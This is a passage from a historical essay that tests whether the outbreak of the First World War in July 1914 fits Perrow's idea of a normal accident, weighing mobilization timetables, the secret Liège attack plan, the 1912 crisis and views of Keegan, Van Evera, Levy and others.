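The historian John Keegan made the strongest claim that leaders did not understand how the plans would interact. He wrote that only two men fully understood the "trigger effect exerted by one mobilization proclamation on another" and how hard deployment would be to stop. They were Sir George Buchanan, Britain's ambassador to Russia, and Jules Cambon, France's ambassador to Germany. *The Outbreak of World War I*, an online essay on the decisions that led to the war, includes this passage and adds that military officials kept the detailed war plans from some senior civilians, so the civilians often failed to realize how far the plans would limit them in a crisis.

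Taken literally, Keegan's claim is too strong. Dobrorolski thought it nearly certain that Germany would join a war against Austria-Hungary. On 26 July Bethmann Hollweg warned Russia about its military measures, which he would have had no reason to do unless he saw where they might lead. Kokovtsov had made the same connection in 1912. Keegan may have meant a fuller understanding, including the details of how each army deployed. On that reading he may be close to right about the diplomats, but his claim applies less well to the general staffs, which had spent years studying one another's railways.

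Trachtenberg argues the opposite, that the Russian leaders knew their preparations could provoke Germany and that everyone understood how quickly matters could then escalate. His first piece of evidence is the secrecy of the preparations, since a government has no need to hide a harmless measure. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because armies hide many routine things from their neighbours.

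A more telling Russian document, from November 1912, recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy's fears while the army prepared. Whoever wrote it saw that Germany would react if it noticed the preparations, and wanted to delay that reaction. The Germans captured the document during the war, and it became known through German books of 1919 and 1924 written to show that Russia had planned the war. That history does not make it inauthentic, but it predates the crisis by twenty months, so it is evidence about Russian military thinking in general and does not show what Sazonov had in mind on 25 July.

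Sean McMeekin goes further than Trachtenberg. According to a review in Berfrois, he concludes that Sazonov knew the partial mobilization could not work, and so knowingly plunged Russia into war. He bases this on what the French and Russian leaders were probably thinking during the state visit to St Petersburg. That is hard to accept, because on 30 July Yanushkevich had to persuade Sazonov that partial mobilization was dangerous, which would have been unnecessary if Sazonov had already known it.

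Trachtenberg's narrower claim survives these objections. It also gets support from the political scientist Dale Copeland, who criticizes Trachtenberg's essay and blames Germany much more than Trachtenberg does. Copeland argues that France and Russia mobilized only because they had come to see war as inevitable within days. If so, they foresaw that war would follow their mobilization.

Berlin's belief that Russia was bluffing is better evidence for the premise. According to a Bavarian diplomat, a senior official at the German foreign office said on 18 July that Russians liked to threaten with the sword but did not much like to draw it for others. On 30 July another Bavarian diplomat reported that Bethmann Hollweg was still unsure whether the measures in Russia and France were just a bluff. So for almost two weeks, German leaders acted on a view of Russia that turned out to be wrong.

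Perrow noticed something similar in operators. As Ohio University's *Book Review* explains, an operator facing ambiguous signs makes a tentative guess about what is happening and acts on it. If the first results fit, he forgets that it was a guess, and later signs against it seem merely puzzling. Perrow thought that the interactions in a normal accident are "incomprehensible for some critical period of time", and the period of belief in a Russian bluff could be the equivalent for 1914. The Russian preparations were evidence against a bluff, but they could also pass for part of one.

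The likeness to Three Mile Island is weaker than it first appears. The relief valve there was already open, and a better instrument would have shown this to the operators. German leaders wanted to know whether Russia would fight, but the Russians were still deciding. As late as the evening of 29 July, the Tsar cancelled one mobilization order and substituted another, so even a perfect intelligence report that afternoon would have described a decision that changed a few hours later. German leaders also gave up their theory fairly quickly once the partial mobilization began, although by then little time remained.

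The Germans also misjudged Russia's will to fight, but they understood well enough how the plans would interact. The plan to attack France first assumed that Russia would mobilize in a general war, and the German staff knew what it would do in that case. Perrow's unexpected interactions are closer to cases where nobody involved knows how the parts of a system can affect each other.

### The secret of Liège

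The attack on Liège comes closest to such an unknown rule, since few people in the German government knew that it had to begin within about three days of the mobilization order. An official who didn't know this would probably have assumed that Germany could call up its army and go on negotiating for a week or more, as Russia could.

If Bethmann Hollweg did not know when the crisis began that German mobilization required an immediate attack on a Belgian fortress, he would have misjudged how much time his diplomacy had. His attempt to restrain Vienna on 30 July would then have resembled the cutting back of the cooling water at Three Mile Island, a sensible action based on a false idea of the system, more than a gamble against a known deadline. The secret plan also connected parts of Europe that a civilian might have thought separate. Russian mobilization led to German mobilization and so to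 the attack on Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed.

Still, the Liège plan falls short of interactive complexity in one respect. In a system accident, the interaction surprises the designers as well as the operators. Moltke and his staff deliberately designed this connection and hid it so that the attack would succeed. The secrecy left the civilians with less understanding than they needed, which did harm if any of them relied on having more time. But Moltke could have corrected this in one conversation with the chancellor, whereas nobody could have told the operators at Three Mile Island about an interaction that the plant's designers had not conceived of.

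It is also uncertain how much the chancellor's ignorance of the Liège plan changed events. Germany's ultimatum to Russia expired on 1 August, and Germany declared war that day, three days before it attacked Belgium. If the chancellor had known about Liège from the start, he might have pressed Vienna earlier, but he might equally have concluded that Germany had to decide sooner, as the generals were telling him.

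### Central control and local discretion

Perrow's theory implies a problem of command as well as a risk of accidents, because tight coupling requires decisions at the centre while complexity requires discretion lower down. In *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that risky systems tended to err towards centralization, which designers and managers usually prefer. He granted that an immediate response from the centre had advantages, and he saw no clear way out of the dilemma except a massive and inefficient redesign.

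The dilemma hardly arose within each army. Central control suits a linear, tightly coupled system, and a timetable that brings hundreds of trains a day to the frontier leaves a corps commander little to decide. The German army had long separated this stage from the fighting. According to Shoults, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, uncle of the chief of staff in 1914, planned in great detail but believed that a plan could only bring the forces to the battle, after which commanders who understood the aim would have to improvise.

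General Scheidemann called up his corps too early during the Russian mobilization, which showed the risk of relying on local judgement. If the Germans had noticed, they would have had good reason to think Russia was already mobilizing against them. Central control worked better on the evening of 29 July, when one telephone call held back the general order.

Both sides of the dilemma appeared in relations between the states. The ambassadors were on the spot, where they could watch one government prepare, and they knew how their own was likely to react. Keegan's two exceptions, Buchanan and Cambon, were both ambassadors. He added that, far from home in an age of slow and formal communication, they carried little weight and failed to convey urgency. They resemble Perrow's operators, who understand the strange interaction but lack the authority to act on it. But greater discretion would have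 helped them only a little, since ambassadors could not have held back the trains.

No one could control the whole system, because each government commanded only its own army and could see only part of the system. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, came closest to managing all of it. On 29 July he warned Germany that Britain would probably intervene in a continental war, and said he could obtain every possible satisfaction for Austria-Hungary through mediation. Two days later he went further, saying that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. This offer might have given all the powers a reason to compromise. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Trachtenberg quotes, thought that Grey had probably not drafted the message when Berlin learned of the Russian general mobilization, and that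 he should have acted six or seven days earlier.

A week's delay by one foreign secretary is weak evidence for a theory about systems, and Grey might have failed even if he had acted sooner. But his position illustrates the difficulty, because to act sooner he would have had to treat the Russian preparations as the start of a European mobilization while the Russians were hiding them and Sazonov was talking about "golden bridges".

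Perrow's other remedy was to loosen the coupling. His example was air traffic control, where technology loosened it by making separation rules and narrow routes feasible, so that aircraft were less likely to meet. The French order of 30 July that kept troops back from the frontier worked similarly. To do the same with mobilization, the powers would have had to agree on a stage at which every army would stop and wait, and the German plan had no such stage.

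## Whether the war was an accident in Perrow's sense

A system prone to system accidents can also fail in other ways. Perrow placed chemical plants among the tightly coupled, complex systems on his chart, yet he did not count the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, as a system accident. So even if the states of Europe were tightly coupled in 1914 and their links were fairly complex, the war was a system accident only if it meets Perrow's definition of one.

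Perrow's meaning of "accident" is narrower than the everyday one. Several failures must interact in a way that nobody could have anticipated, and tight coupling must spread the result. In the purest case, he wrote in *Accidents, Normal*, "no one did anything seriously wrong". The summary of TIME's *What Historians Get Wrong About World War I* (2014) uses the word to mean a mistake when it denies that the world blundered into the war by accident. The reviewer of Bracken's book in The New York Review of Books wrote that a war started by jumpy warning systems would be "accidental" only in the sense that the belligerents had not wanted it.

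### Failures, surprise and care

Bracken conceded that there were no failures, writing that in the summer of 1914 "everything functioned the way it was supposed to". HistoryNet describes millions of men reporting for duty and boarding their trains "with a really remarkable absence of confusion". This overstates how smoothly mobilization went in Austria-Hungary, whose trains ran late, and in Russia, where General Scheidemann called up his corps before he had a valid order. But the late trains played no part in any government's decision for war, and there is no sign that the Germans noticed Scheidemann's mistake. Without these problems, the war would probably have begun on the same day.

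The surprises Perrow had in mind come from hidden interactions. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a page of extracts from his book, describes the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, grew thinner in the heat, and leaked along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a path from the tank to the engine room. Perrow contrasted this with visible interactions, such as a crane's cable giving way above a boiler. The operator sees it happen and knows what will come next, even though it is not part of the production process.

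The staffs on both sides expected Russian mobilization to lead to the invasion of Belgium, which makes the link closer to a component failure accident than a system accident in Perrow's terms. Perrow did allow for interactions that designers intended but that operators forget because they seldom occur, and the attack on Liège comes closest to these. However, most of Germany's civilian leaders had never been told about the planned attack, so they could not have forgotten it.

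Perrow's 2012 definition says that everyone must try very hard to play safe, and this is the hardest requirement for the war to meet. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia on purpose, Germany let it go ahead in the belief that Russia was bluffing, and Russia hid its preparations. None of the three was putting safety first, whether or not they wanted a general war. The best example of caution is the French order to keep troops ten kilometres behind the frontier, but even that had a second purpose. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, President Poincaré insisted on it so that no stray incident could weaken the French claim that Germany was the aggressor.

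Perrow thought that an accident would eventually have happened at Three Mile Island even with more care. The mobilization plans of 1914, by contrast, would almost certainly not have produced a war if every government had been doing its best to avoid one, because a mobilization plan does nothing until somebody orders it. A reactor runs every day, and small faults occur in it whether or not anyone is careless. Nuclear warning systems also run every day, which is one reason Sagan could apply Perrow's theory to them more easily than anyone can apply it to the armies of 1914.

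### The cases Perrow refused

Perrow refused to call some disasters normal accidents even though they looked like good evidence for his theory. In 1984 he had predicted a major nuclear accident, and Chernobyl and Fukushima followed, but in his 2012 essay he counted neither as a normal accident. The company that ran Fukushima had admitted that it knew of the earthquake and tsunami dangers and chose to ignore them, and that it had evaded regulations and trained its workers badly. He put Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in the same class as Fukushima, and judged that complexity and coupling had contributed to these disasters but had not caused them.

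Perrow's closest precedent for 1914 is the financial crisis of 2008, which also involved many separate organizations. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, concluded that preventing another would require making the financial system less complex and less tightly coupled. They also discussed wrongdoing, so they did not treat the crisis as blameless. In the same volume, Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, accepted that the system was complex and tightly coupled but denied that this had caused the crisis. He wrote that key people had known of the great risks to which they were exposing their firms, clients and society, and that complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive.

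Much of that verdict applies to July 1914. Leaders in several capitals took a risk they could see, some of them hid what they were doing, and the alliances and war plans then spread a Balkan war across the continent. The parallel is weaker on motive, since Perrow accused the financiers of serving personal ends, which few people say of Bethmann Hollweg or Sazonov. The leaders of 1914 also seem to have misjudged how bad the result would be. Herwig writes that "the system worked as intended, but with effects no one expected". For Perrow, though, the surprise has to lie in how the parts interact rather than in the scale of the damage.

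Perrow's exclusions are hard to apply because large, avoidable mistakes can always be found after a disaster, as he knew. Less than a year after Bhopal, another plant of the same company, in West Virginia, had a similar accident. Inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before, but when they came back they called it an accident waiting to happen. A historian who knows about August 1914 may be judging July in the same way. But it takes no hindsight to see that Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia was dangerous, or that Russia had a reason to hide its preparations. Both governments knew what they were doing, although they did not know how it would end.

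The war's improbability does not show that it was a system accident. The moderator of a discussion in Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014) remarked that historians had recently called the war improbable, since the powers had managed earlier Balkan crises. Bhopal was improbable too. Hundreds of plants could have had such a disaster, and the US government counted 17 releases in twenty years with the same potential, but the wind, the warnings and the people nearby did not combine in any of them as they did at Bhopal. Perrow concluded that catastrophes are rare because so much has to coincide, and he still called Bhopal avoidable. July 1914 may have needed a similar run of bad luck without being a system accident.

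### Failures of information and diplomacy

Defenders of the label can reply that Bracken conceded too much. He was thinking of machinery and orders, but Perrow's much broader idea of failure covered design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment. A false belief in a foreign ministry could therefore count as a failure, just as a stuck valve could.

Perrow's own cases support this. He described "noncollision course collisions", in which two ships that would have passed safely turn and ram each other. Small failures had given the mariners a false picture of what the other ship was doing, and each turn made sense within that picture. He also praised Scott Snook's study of a friendly fire accident, in which two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying UN peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear, the helicopters were on an announced flight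 plan, and the fighters had flown past to look at them. Snook traced the deaths to many small mistakes and faulty mental pictures, combined with a poor fit between the organizations involved.

The two ships are the best analogy for 1914 in Perrow's work, because neither captain commanded the other's vessel and each reacted to what he thought the other was doing. But both captains wanted to avoid a collision, whereas many of the possible failures in 1914 were things somebody had decided to do.

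| What went wrong | Perrow's category | Mistake or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Germany kept no current plan for deployment in the east | Design | Policy |
| Russia had no plan for a partial mobilization | Design | Partly an unfinished reform |
| Few German civilians knew about the attack on Liège | Procedures | Policy |
| Sazonov assured Germany that Russia was taking no steps against it | Operators | Policy |
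| Berlin believed that Russia was bluffing | Operators | Mistake |
| Grey made his strongest offer only on 31 July | Operators | Mistake, in hindsight |
| Scheidemann called up his corps too early | Operators | Mistake |

Of the mistakes, only the belief that Russia was bluffing clearly shaped events. Bethmann Hollweg tried to restrain Vienna as soon as he began to doubt it. Grey's delay may have mattered too, but there is nothing mysterious about how a late warning leaves a false belief uncorrected. Russia's secrecy was also meant to keep Berlin in the dark, so Russia intended much of Berlin's confusion. Perrow's theory has no obvious place for a failure that one operator deliberately causes in another.

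### Europe as the system

The other reply is that the system was Europe, so it does not matter that each army worked. Bracken had good reason to draw the boundary there. He later took the same approach to nuclear weapons in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019), which treats the command systems of at least eighteen countries as parts of one global system. Perrow's remark that a whole field of organizations can have a system accident also supports this boundary.

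If the system is Europe as a whole, it is hard to say what would count as its failure. A power plant has a purpose, and an accident interrupts it. Bracken wrote that institutions designed to protect the peace had moved the nations of Europe into war, but only some of the armies had that purpose. The German plan, for example, was designed to beat France quickly.

Widening the boundary of the system from a single army to all of Europe also makes the requirement of care harder to satisfy, because the people involved then include the Austro-Hungarian leaders who wanted to crush Serbia. Officers within a single army tried very hard to make everything go right, but there were few failures to explain. There were plenty of misunderstandings across Europe, but no choice of boundary gives both the failures and the care.

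If the definition of a system accident is relaxed enough to include 1914, it is difficult to exclude other wars. In most wars at least one government misjudged its enemy, since one side usually loses, and both sides often regret the result. If any misjudgement counts as a failure and any two enemies count as a system, nearly every war is a system accident, and the term no longer distinguishes 1914 from the others.

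A war could still meet the strict definition. If the four misread reports of the Suez night in 1956 had set off NATO's nuclear plan, the resulting war, unlike that of 1914, would have come from several innocent faults and coincidences that nobody expected to combine, among people who were mostly trying to avoid it.

### Reliable parts and an unsafe whole

Another way to keep Bracken's observation is to stop looking for failures. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), argue that Perrow and his opponents in high reliability theory both confuse reliability with safety. Nancy Leveson is an MIT engineer who works on the safety of complex systems. In her field, reliability is the probability that a component will do what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable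 losses. A component can therefore be reliable in a system that is unsafe.

Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors gave off brief false signals, as expected. The software, as specified, treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Each part did what its designers had asked, but they had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact. Similarly, before a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, separate people had made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how those decisions would combine.

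This fits Perrow's definition much less well than it fits Bracken's sentence about everything functioning. Leveson and colleagues describe a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while poisoning the people around it. The German railways likewise delivered two million men reliably. Leveson and colleagues also point out that safety and reliability can conflict. Liège is a good example, because the speed and secrecy that made the attack more likely to succeed also left the government less able to stop it. Perrow's theory is harder to apply here because he excluded harms that occur by design. The Ohio University *Book Review* gives the pollution from burning fossil fuels as an example of such harm.

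Leveson and her colleagues ask which constraint was missing rather than which part broke. A constraint is a rule about how the parts may act together, such as the rule that the power must be off when the door to a high-voltage source is open. Someone has to enforce it, and that person needs an accurate picture of the system and reports that keep the picture up to date. In 1914 a useful constraint would have been that no precaution by one state should force another to attack. Nobody had the authority to enforce it, and Berlin's picture of Russia was wrong for much of the crisis.

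A sensible precaution can be dangerous. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, because the sky around the ship is usually empty and the plane can climb away safely. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway. Mobilizing as a precaution created a similar danger, since it protected a country against a surprise attack but gave its neighbour a reason to hurry. The French withdrawal from the frontier was more like the carrier case, because it reduced the risk of an incident without threatening anyone.

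This account keeps several of Bracken's ideas. A system can do harm when no part of it has failed, and the links between armies matter as much as the armies. The causes of a disaster may also go back years, because the engineers write that if one event had not triggered the loss, another would have. That claim is as doubtful for 1914 as Bracken's similar one, since the crises of 1912 and 1913 passed without a general war. The account drops the ratchet. In the engineers' view, designers usually choose how tightly to couple a system, often for efficiency, and can choose otherwise. The German staff chose to begin its attack within days of mobilization, which the railways did not require. The account also doesn't need to claim that leaders lost control of events, because it treats them as controllers who did or did not carry out their duties.

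The engineers' account has a weakness much like the one in the replies on Perrow's behalf. There is no authority above sovereign states, so anybody can explain any war by saying that a constraint was missing. The term "unacceptable loss" also assumes that people agree on what is unacceptable. The engineers define an accident as an unplanned loss, but Austria-Hungary had planned its war with Serbia, so the word is wrong for that part of the war.

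The explanation becomes testable when it names a constraint that somebody could have imposed. One candidate is a rule that no German soldier could cross a frontier until the chancellor and the Kaiser had given a separate order after mobilization. It would have needed no treaty and no authority above the states. It would also have worked however the crisis had started. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives a similar example, in which a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Germany would have lost the surprise at Liège, and Moltke would have fought hard against that. Whether the rule would have kept the peace depends on what Bethmann Hollweg and the Kaiser would have done with the extra days.

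## How much the tight plans explain

What Bethmann Hollweg and the Kaiser would have done with a few extra days depends on what they wanted, and the same is true of every other government. The view that the plans determined events in 1914 treats three questions as one: why there was a war, why it spread from the Balkans to all the great powers, and why the diplomats had so few days to stop it. Tight coupling might explain one of these well and another hardly at all.

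### What the leaders wanted

Herwig largely rejects the idea that Europe stumbled into war. After Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, four other European powers joined in a linked series of decisions, and the decision-makers in each recognized the hazards. As Herwig reads the evidence, they acted on calculations of national interest in a competition they thought they understood. They could still have misunderstood that competition, even though they chose deliberately. Herwig therefore refutes the claim that nobody chose the war, but leaves open how many alternatives the leaders still had when they chose.

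In *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990), the political scientist Jack Levy weighed whether the war was better explained by the leaders' interests and the constraints they worked under or by their mismanagement of the crisis. Summarizing the result more than a decade later, he wrote that war was already highly probable on the day of the assassination, because of the structure of power and alliances, what the leaders wanted, and each state's domestic problems. The leaders had a little room to maneuver, and it shrank as the crisis went on. Rigid military routines, the subject of Levy's 1986 article, are a natural explanation for some of the shrinking, but the high probability at the start had mostly other causes.

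Levy also argued in the Cambridge Blog discussion that the leaders in Berlin and Vienna most wanted a local war in the Balkans, and preferred a continental war against Russia and France to peace, even a peace that favored Austria-Hungary. The worst outcome for Bethmann Hollweg was a world war that included Britain. A government with these preferences can end up in a European war without being forced into it by a mobilization timetable, if it believes that Britain will stay out.

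German leaders' motive for preferring war to peace was Russia's growth. A Russian programme would enlarge the army by 40 per cent and the officer corps by 29 per cent by 1917, and they doubted that they could win a war on two fronts after that. Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the German foreign office, recalled after the war that Moltke had asked him in May 1914 to conduct a policy aimed at provoking a war soon. Jagow had an obvious reason to blame a soldier, but he had argued along similar lines in a telegram of 18 July 1914. He wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that if the conflict offered itself, "we ought not to shirk it".

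Historians still disagree about how far this thinking amounted to a policy. In the same Cambridge Blog discussion, John Röhl, the Kaiser's biographer, described a carefully laid but disastrously miscalculated plan to unleash a war, while the diplomatic historian Thomas Otte thought the Germans had no plan at all. When the Austro-Hungarian ambassador asked for support in early July, the Kaiser at first warned of European complications and then, after lunch, promised to stand by his ally. If Röhl is right, the mobilization timetables explain little beyond how Germany carried out its policy. They matter more on Otte's account, since a government with no plan is more likely to fall back on the one its general staff has ready.

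Historians disagree much less about Austria-Hungary. Röhl points out that on 7 July Vienna told its envoy in Belgrade to break off relations however Serbia replied to the ultimatum, which was delivered sixteen days later. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, held out for a diplomatic success instead of a war, but he gave way by the middle of the month. No great power was mobilizing yet, so no timetable was running. The coupling of the plans therefore does not explain why there was a war, because the Austro-Hungarian leaders had weeks to think about going to war and decided to do it.

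### Belief in the attack

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, traced the timetables to the belief that the attacker had the advantage and that wars would be short. European soldiers and much of the public came to believe this in the decades before 1914, even though machine guns, barbed wire, better rifles and railways had all strengthened the defender.

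The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a proof that better guns helped the attack. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000, and every man fires once a minute. The attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man can fire ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders. The proof also assumes that men running across open ground shoot as fast and as well as men lying behind cover, and that they are no easier to hit.

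How much the timetables mattered depends on how much a day was worth. Van Evera gives three conditions for a state to gain by moving first. It must be able to keep some of its preparations secret, those preparations must shift the balance of forces, and the shift must let it conquer or hold more territory. If any of the three fails, a government can let its neighbor start first. European leaders overestimated the territory at stake because they overestimated the strength of the attack, and some also overestimated how much they could keep secret. Sazonov apparently thought that Russia could begin general mobilization without announcing it, until the notices went up in the streets. Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11:45 the next morning, less than eighteen hours after the order went out, and Germany ordered preliminary mobilization just over an hour later.

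The German plan followed from the same belief by steps that were each reasonable. The planners assumed that France would attack if Germany fought Russia. They thought that Germany, which mobilized fastest, would be strongest relative to its enemies at the outset. They considered France easier to reach and quicker to beat than Russia, and they expected any British army to arrive too late to matter. On these assumptions, Germany had to attack France at once, and to do that it had to take Liège by surprise. Van Evera thinks that Germany should have kept the elder Moltke's last plan, which called for a limited attack in the east and a defense in the west. Under that plan, Germany would not have needed to take Liège and so could have mobilized without starting to fight within days.

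Even if the belief produced the schedule, the schedule could still have had an effect of its own, because a belief has to act through something and a plan can keep constraining people after they change their minds. The test is whether the plans ever bound a leader who wanted something different from what the planners had assumed, and they did so on two evenings. On 29 July the Tsar wanted less than a general mobilization, and his staff could offer him only an improvised alternative. On 1 August the Kaiser wanted to fight only in the east, and Moltke had no current plan for that. So the plans had some independent force, but they constrained only these two rulers, and for no more than about a day each.

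Van Evera himself calls the role of the inflexible Russian plans overblown. He argues that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one, so a flexible Russian plan would have changed little. This fits Jagow's warning to the Russians on 29 July that Germany would have to mobilize even if they mobilized only against Austria-Hungary. But by Van Evera's own account, German leaders had earlier encouraged the Russians to think that Germany would tolerate a partial mobilization, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg spent that night pressing Vienna to settle. It is hard to see why he would have done so if Germany had already decided to attack, though the generals were probably ready to.

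His larger thesis has two weaknesses. First, much of his evidence about delay comes from the self-interested warnings of the general staffs, and he accepts that the leaders' motives have to be inferred from clues. Second, the European powers had adopted their offensive doctrines between 1892 and 1913, so the belief was already widespread during crises that ended peacefully.

### The crisis of December 1912

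Levy and Vasquez's *The Outbreak of the First World War* quotes the historian Paul Kennedy's warning that the war offers so much data that "conclusions can be drawn from it to suit any a priori hypothesis". Comparing 1914 with earlier crises partly solves this problem. A factor present in both 1912 and 1914 cannot by itself explain why only the second crisis ended in a general war.

In autumn 1912 Serbia wanted a corridor to the Adriatic, and Austria-Hungary refused to accept it. According to Röhl in the Cambridge Blog discussion, Germany had by then decided to back Austria-Hungary even if that meant war with Russia. Bethmann Hollweg told the prime ministers of the south German states this in confidence on 28 November and repeated it to the Reichstag on 2 December. The next day Lord Haldane, speaking for Grey, told the German ambassador that Britain could not tolerate the crushing of France.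 On 8 December the Kaiser met his generals and admirals, and they decided to withdraw the support Germany had promised Austria-Hungary.

| | 1912 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| What raised the danger | 2 December: Bethmann Hollweg publicly backs Austria-Hungary | 23 July: Austria-Hungary delivers its ultimatum |
| British warning to Germany | 3 December | 29 July |
| Interval | One day | Six days |
| German response | 8 December: leaders decide to withdraw support | 30 July: Bethmann Hollweg presses Vienna to settle |
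| Austria-Hungary | 11 December: gives up the attack on Serbia | At war since 28 July, and refuses |

Nine days passed between the Reichstag speech and the Austro-Hungarian retreat in 1912, and nine between the ultimatum and the German declaration of war on Russia in 1914. The time available was therefore about the same, but the British warning came earlier in the 1912 crisis, before Austria-Hungary had attacked anyone. In 1914 it reached Berlin the day after the declaration of war on Serbia.

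Röhl found the main record of the meeting of 8 December and has defended its importance for decades, so his reading needs some caution. Otte thinks the meeting was poorly coordinated, since Bethmann Hollweg was not there, and that no systematic preparation for war followed. His objections mainly concern whether Germany was already planning the war of 1914, and they do much less to weaken the simpler point that Germany held back after a British warning.

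The plans of 1912 also differed slightly from those of 1914. Germany kept a separate plan for deployment in the east until April 1913, so its leaders had an option in the 1912 crisis that they lacked in 1914. This difference probably did not decide the outcome, because Germany backed away before it had to choose a front.

The 1912 crisis may also have tightened the coupling between the armies. Austria-Hungary secretly mobilized troops in Galicia that year, and Van Evera reports that the Russian army was horrified to discover afterwards that its intelligence had missed this. Russia took no countermeasures at the time because it didn't know about the mobilization. But a Russian observer thought the experience contributed to Russia's unwillingness to delay its own mobilization in July 1914. The two armies had been loosely coupled partly because one of them was badly informed, and the Russians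 set out to correct that. This possible change weakens the argument that coupling cannot explain 1914 because the same plans existed in 1912.

Other things had changed more than the plans. The Balkan Wars had strengthened Serbia and forced Austria-Hungary to divert troops from the Russian front to the Balkans, which left Germany more exposed. In a 2021 comparison, Levy and the historian William Mulligan stressed these changes and the loss of Franz Ferdinand, who had argued for peace in Vienna. On that argument, the murder supplied a pretext for war and also removed someone who might have argued against using it. Neither change had anything to do with railways. Levy had earlier called what was different about 1914 one of the most critical unanswered questions, and the plans alone do not look like a promising answer.

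### Where the days went

For most of the 37 days of the crisis, the diplomats had little to work with. The ultimatum came 25 days after the assassination, Russia ordered general mobilization seven days later, and Britain declared war five days after that. Military schedules played a different role in each of these periods.

The Austro-Hungarian government was slow during the first 25 days. Otte, in the Cambridge Blog discussion, blames the awkward constitution that joined the two halves of the empire, a still mostly agricultural economy, and short-term tactical calculations. He also blames Conrad, who wanted to destroy Serbia's army and needed time to prepare. Otte thinks a swift, limited strike, such as occupying Belgrade and then making political demands, would not have brought in the other powers. The Romanian prime minister said that Europe would have sympathized with Vienna if it had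 acted immediately, and Mulligan agrees that a quick and very limited strike might have stayed local. This is conjecture, and Russia might have reacted badly to any occupation of Belgrade. But if they are right, Austria-Hungary was too slow in early July to fight the small war that Europe might have accepted, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that the crisis moved too fast.

The delay also used up other governments' time without their knowing it. On 6 July a senior British diplomat, Arthur Nicolson, wrote cheerfully that his office had no very urgent question to deal with in the rest of Europe. The ultimatum, when it came, had a 48-hour deadline. Austria-Hungary declared war five days after delivering it, and Van Evera quotes a German diplomat who said the purpose was to forestall mediation. Van Evera thinks Germany's strategy from the start was to present a quick fait accompli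 and then offer conciliatory words. The shortage of time in this middle week was therefore largely deliberate. Military schedules also contributed somewhat, because Russia mobilized slowly and so began preparing on 25 July.

The last five days were different. Once Russia had ordered general mobilization, the German staff measured its disadvantage in hours, and the German plan made an attack part of mobilization. Grey made his last proposals while armies were already moving, which left little time for diplomacy. These days are the strongest evidence for coupling as an explanation, but they are only five of the crisis's 37 days and came after the Balkan war had started.

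British ignorance made those days worse. British leaders did not know that German mobilization meant an immediate attack, so they put much of their effort into schemes that assumed talks could continue after the armies had mobilized. Grey later wrote that he had not thought Russian or French mobilization an unreasonable precaution. Germany had many chances to explain what its mobilization would lead to and did not take them, probably because an explanation would have drawn attention to Liège.

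### Why the war spread

A war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia became a war among five great powers partly because the German plan answered a Russian threat by invading Belgium and France. Tight coupling may not explain all of this, because the plan's effect depended on where it sent the army as well as on how little delay it allowed.

The direction of Germany's plan did more than its tightness to widen the war, and the German staff chose that direction for strategic reasons. If Germany had planned to mobilize, wait two weeks at the frontier and then attack France through Belgium, the plan would have been much looser, but it would have spread the war just as widely unless those two weeks produced a settlement. If Germany had instead had a rigid timetable for a war in the east alone, its trains would have been as hard to stop, but German troops would not have entered Belgium.

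Alliances would have drawn in some of the powers in any case. On 1 August the British ambassador in Paris reported that France could hardly stay quiet during a war between Germany and Russia, since the Germans would beat the Russians first and then turn on the French. Winston Churchill later wrote that the Entente powers, France, Russia and Britain, did not dare to separate, because each would then have faced the next crisis alone. So the German plan probably changed how France entered the war more than whether it did.

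It is harder to say how much the tight plans explain Britain's entry. Van Evera thinks Britain would have fought even if Germany had left Belgium alone, though he grants the invasion produced the quick decision of 4 August. Levy, in the Cambridge Blog discussion, puts more weight on the divisions in London, where Grey thought any war between Germany and France called for British intervention, but many of his colleagues needed a more concrete and imminent threat that Germany would dominate the continent. If Levy is right, the German timetable mattered because it supplied that threat almost at once, and a slower or eastern plan might have kept Britain out for weeks or months.

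### A pause of five days

Suppose that at noon on 30 July, before the Russian general order went out, every great power had agreed to take no further military steps for five days. The pause would have ended at noon on 4 August, the day German troops actually invaded Belgium. Because all the armies would have stopped together, none would have fallen behind the others in reaching the frontier. We can only guess what the governments would have done with the time, but some guesses are better supported than others.

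Austria-Hungary had the least use for a pause, since it was already at war with Serbia and did not want mediation. The precedent of 1912 suggests that only the loss of German support would have changed its position. Bethmann Hollweg did at one point threaten to abandon his ally, but at about the same time Moltke was urging the Austro-Hungarian staff to mobilize. A pause would have given Berlin time to send one message, but whether that message urged restraint or mobilization would have depended on which of the two men prevailed.

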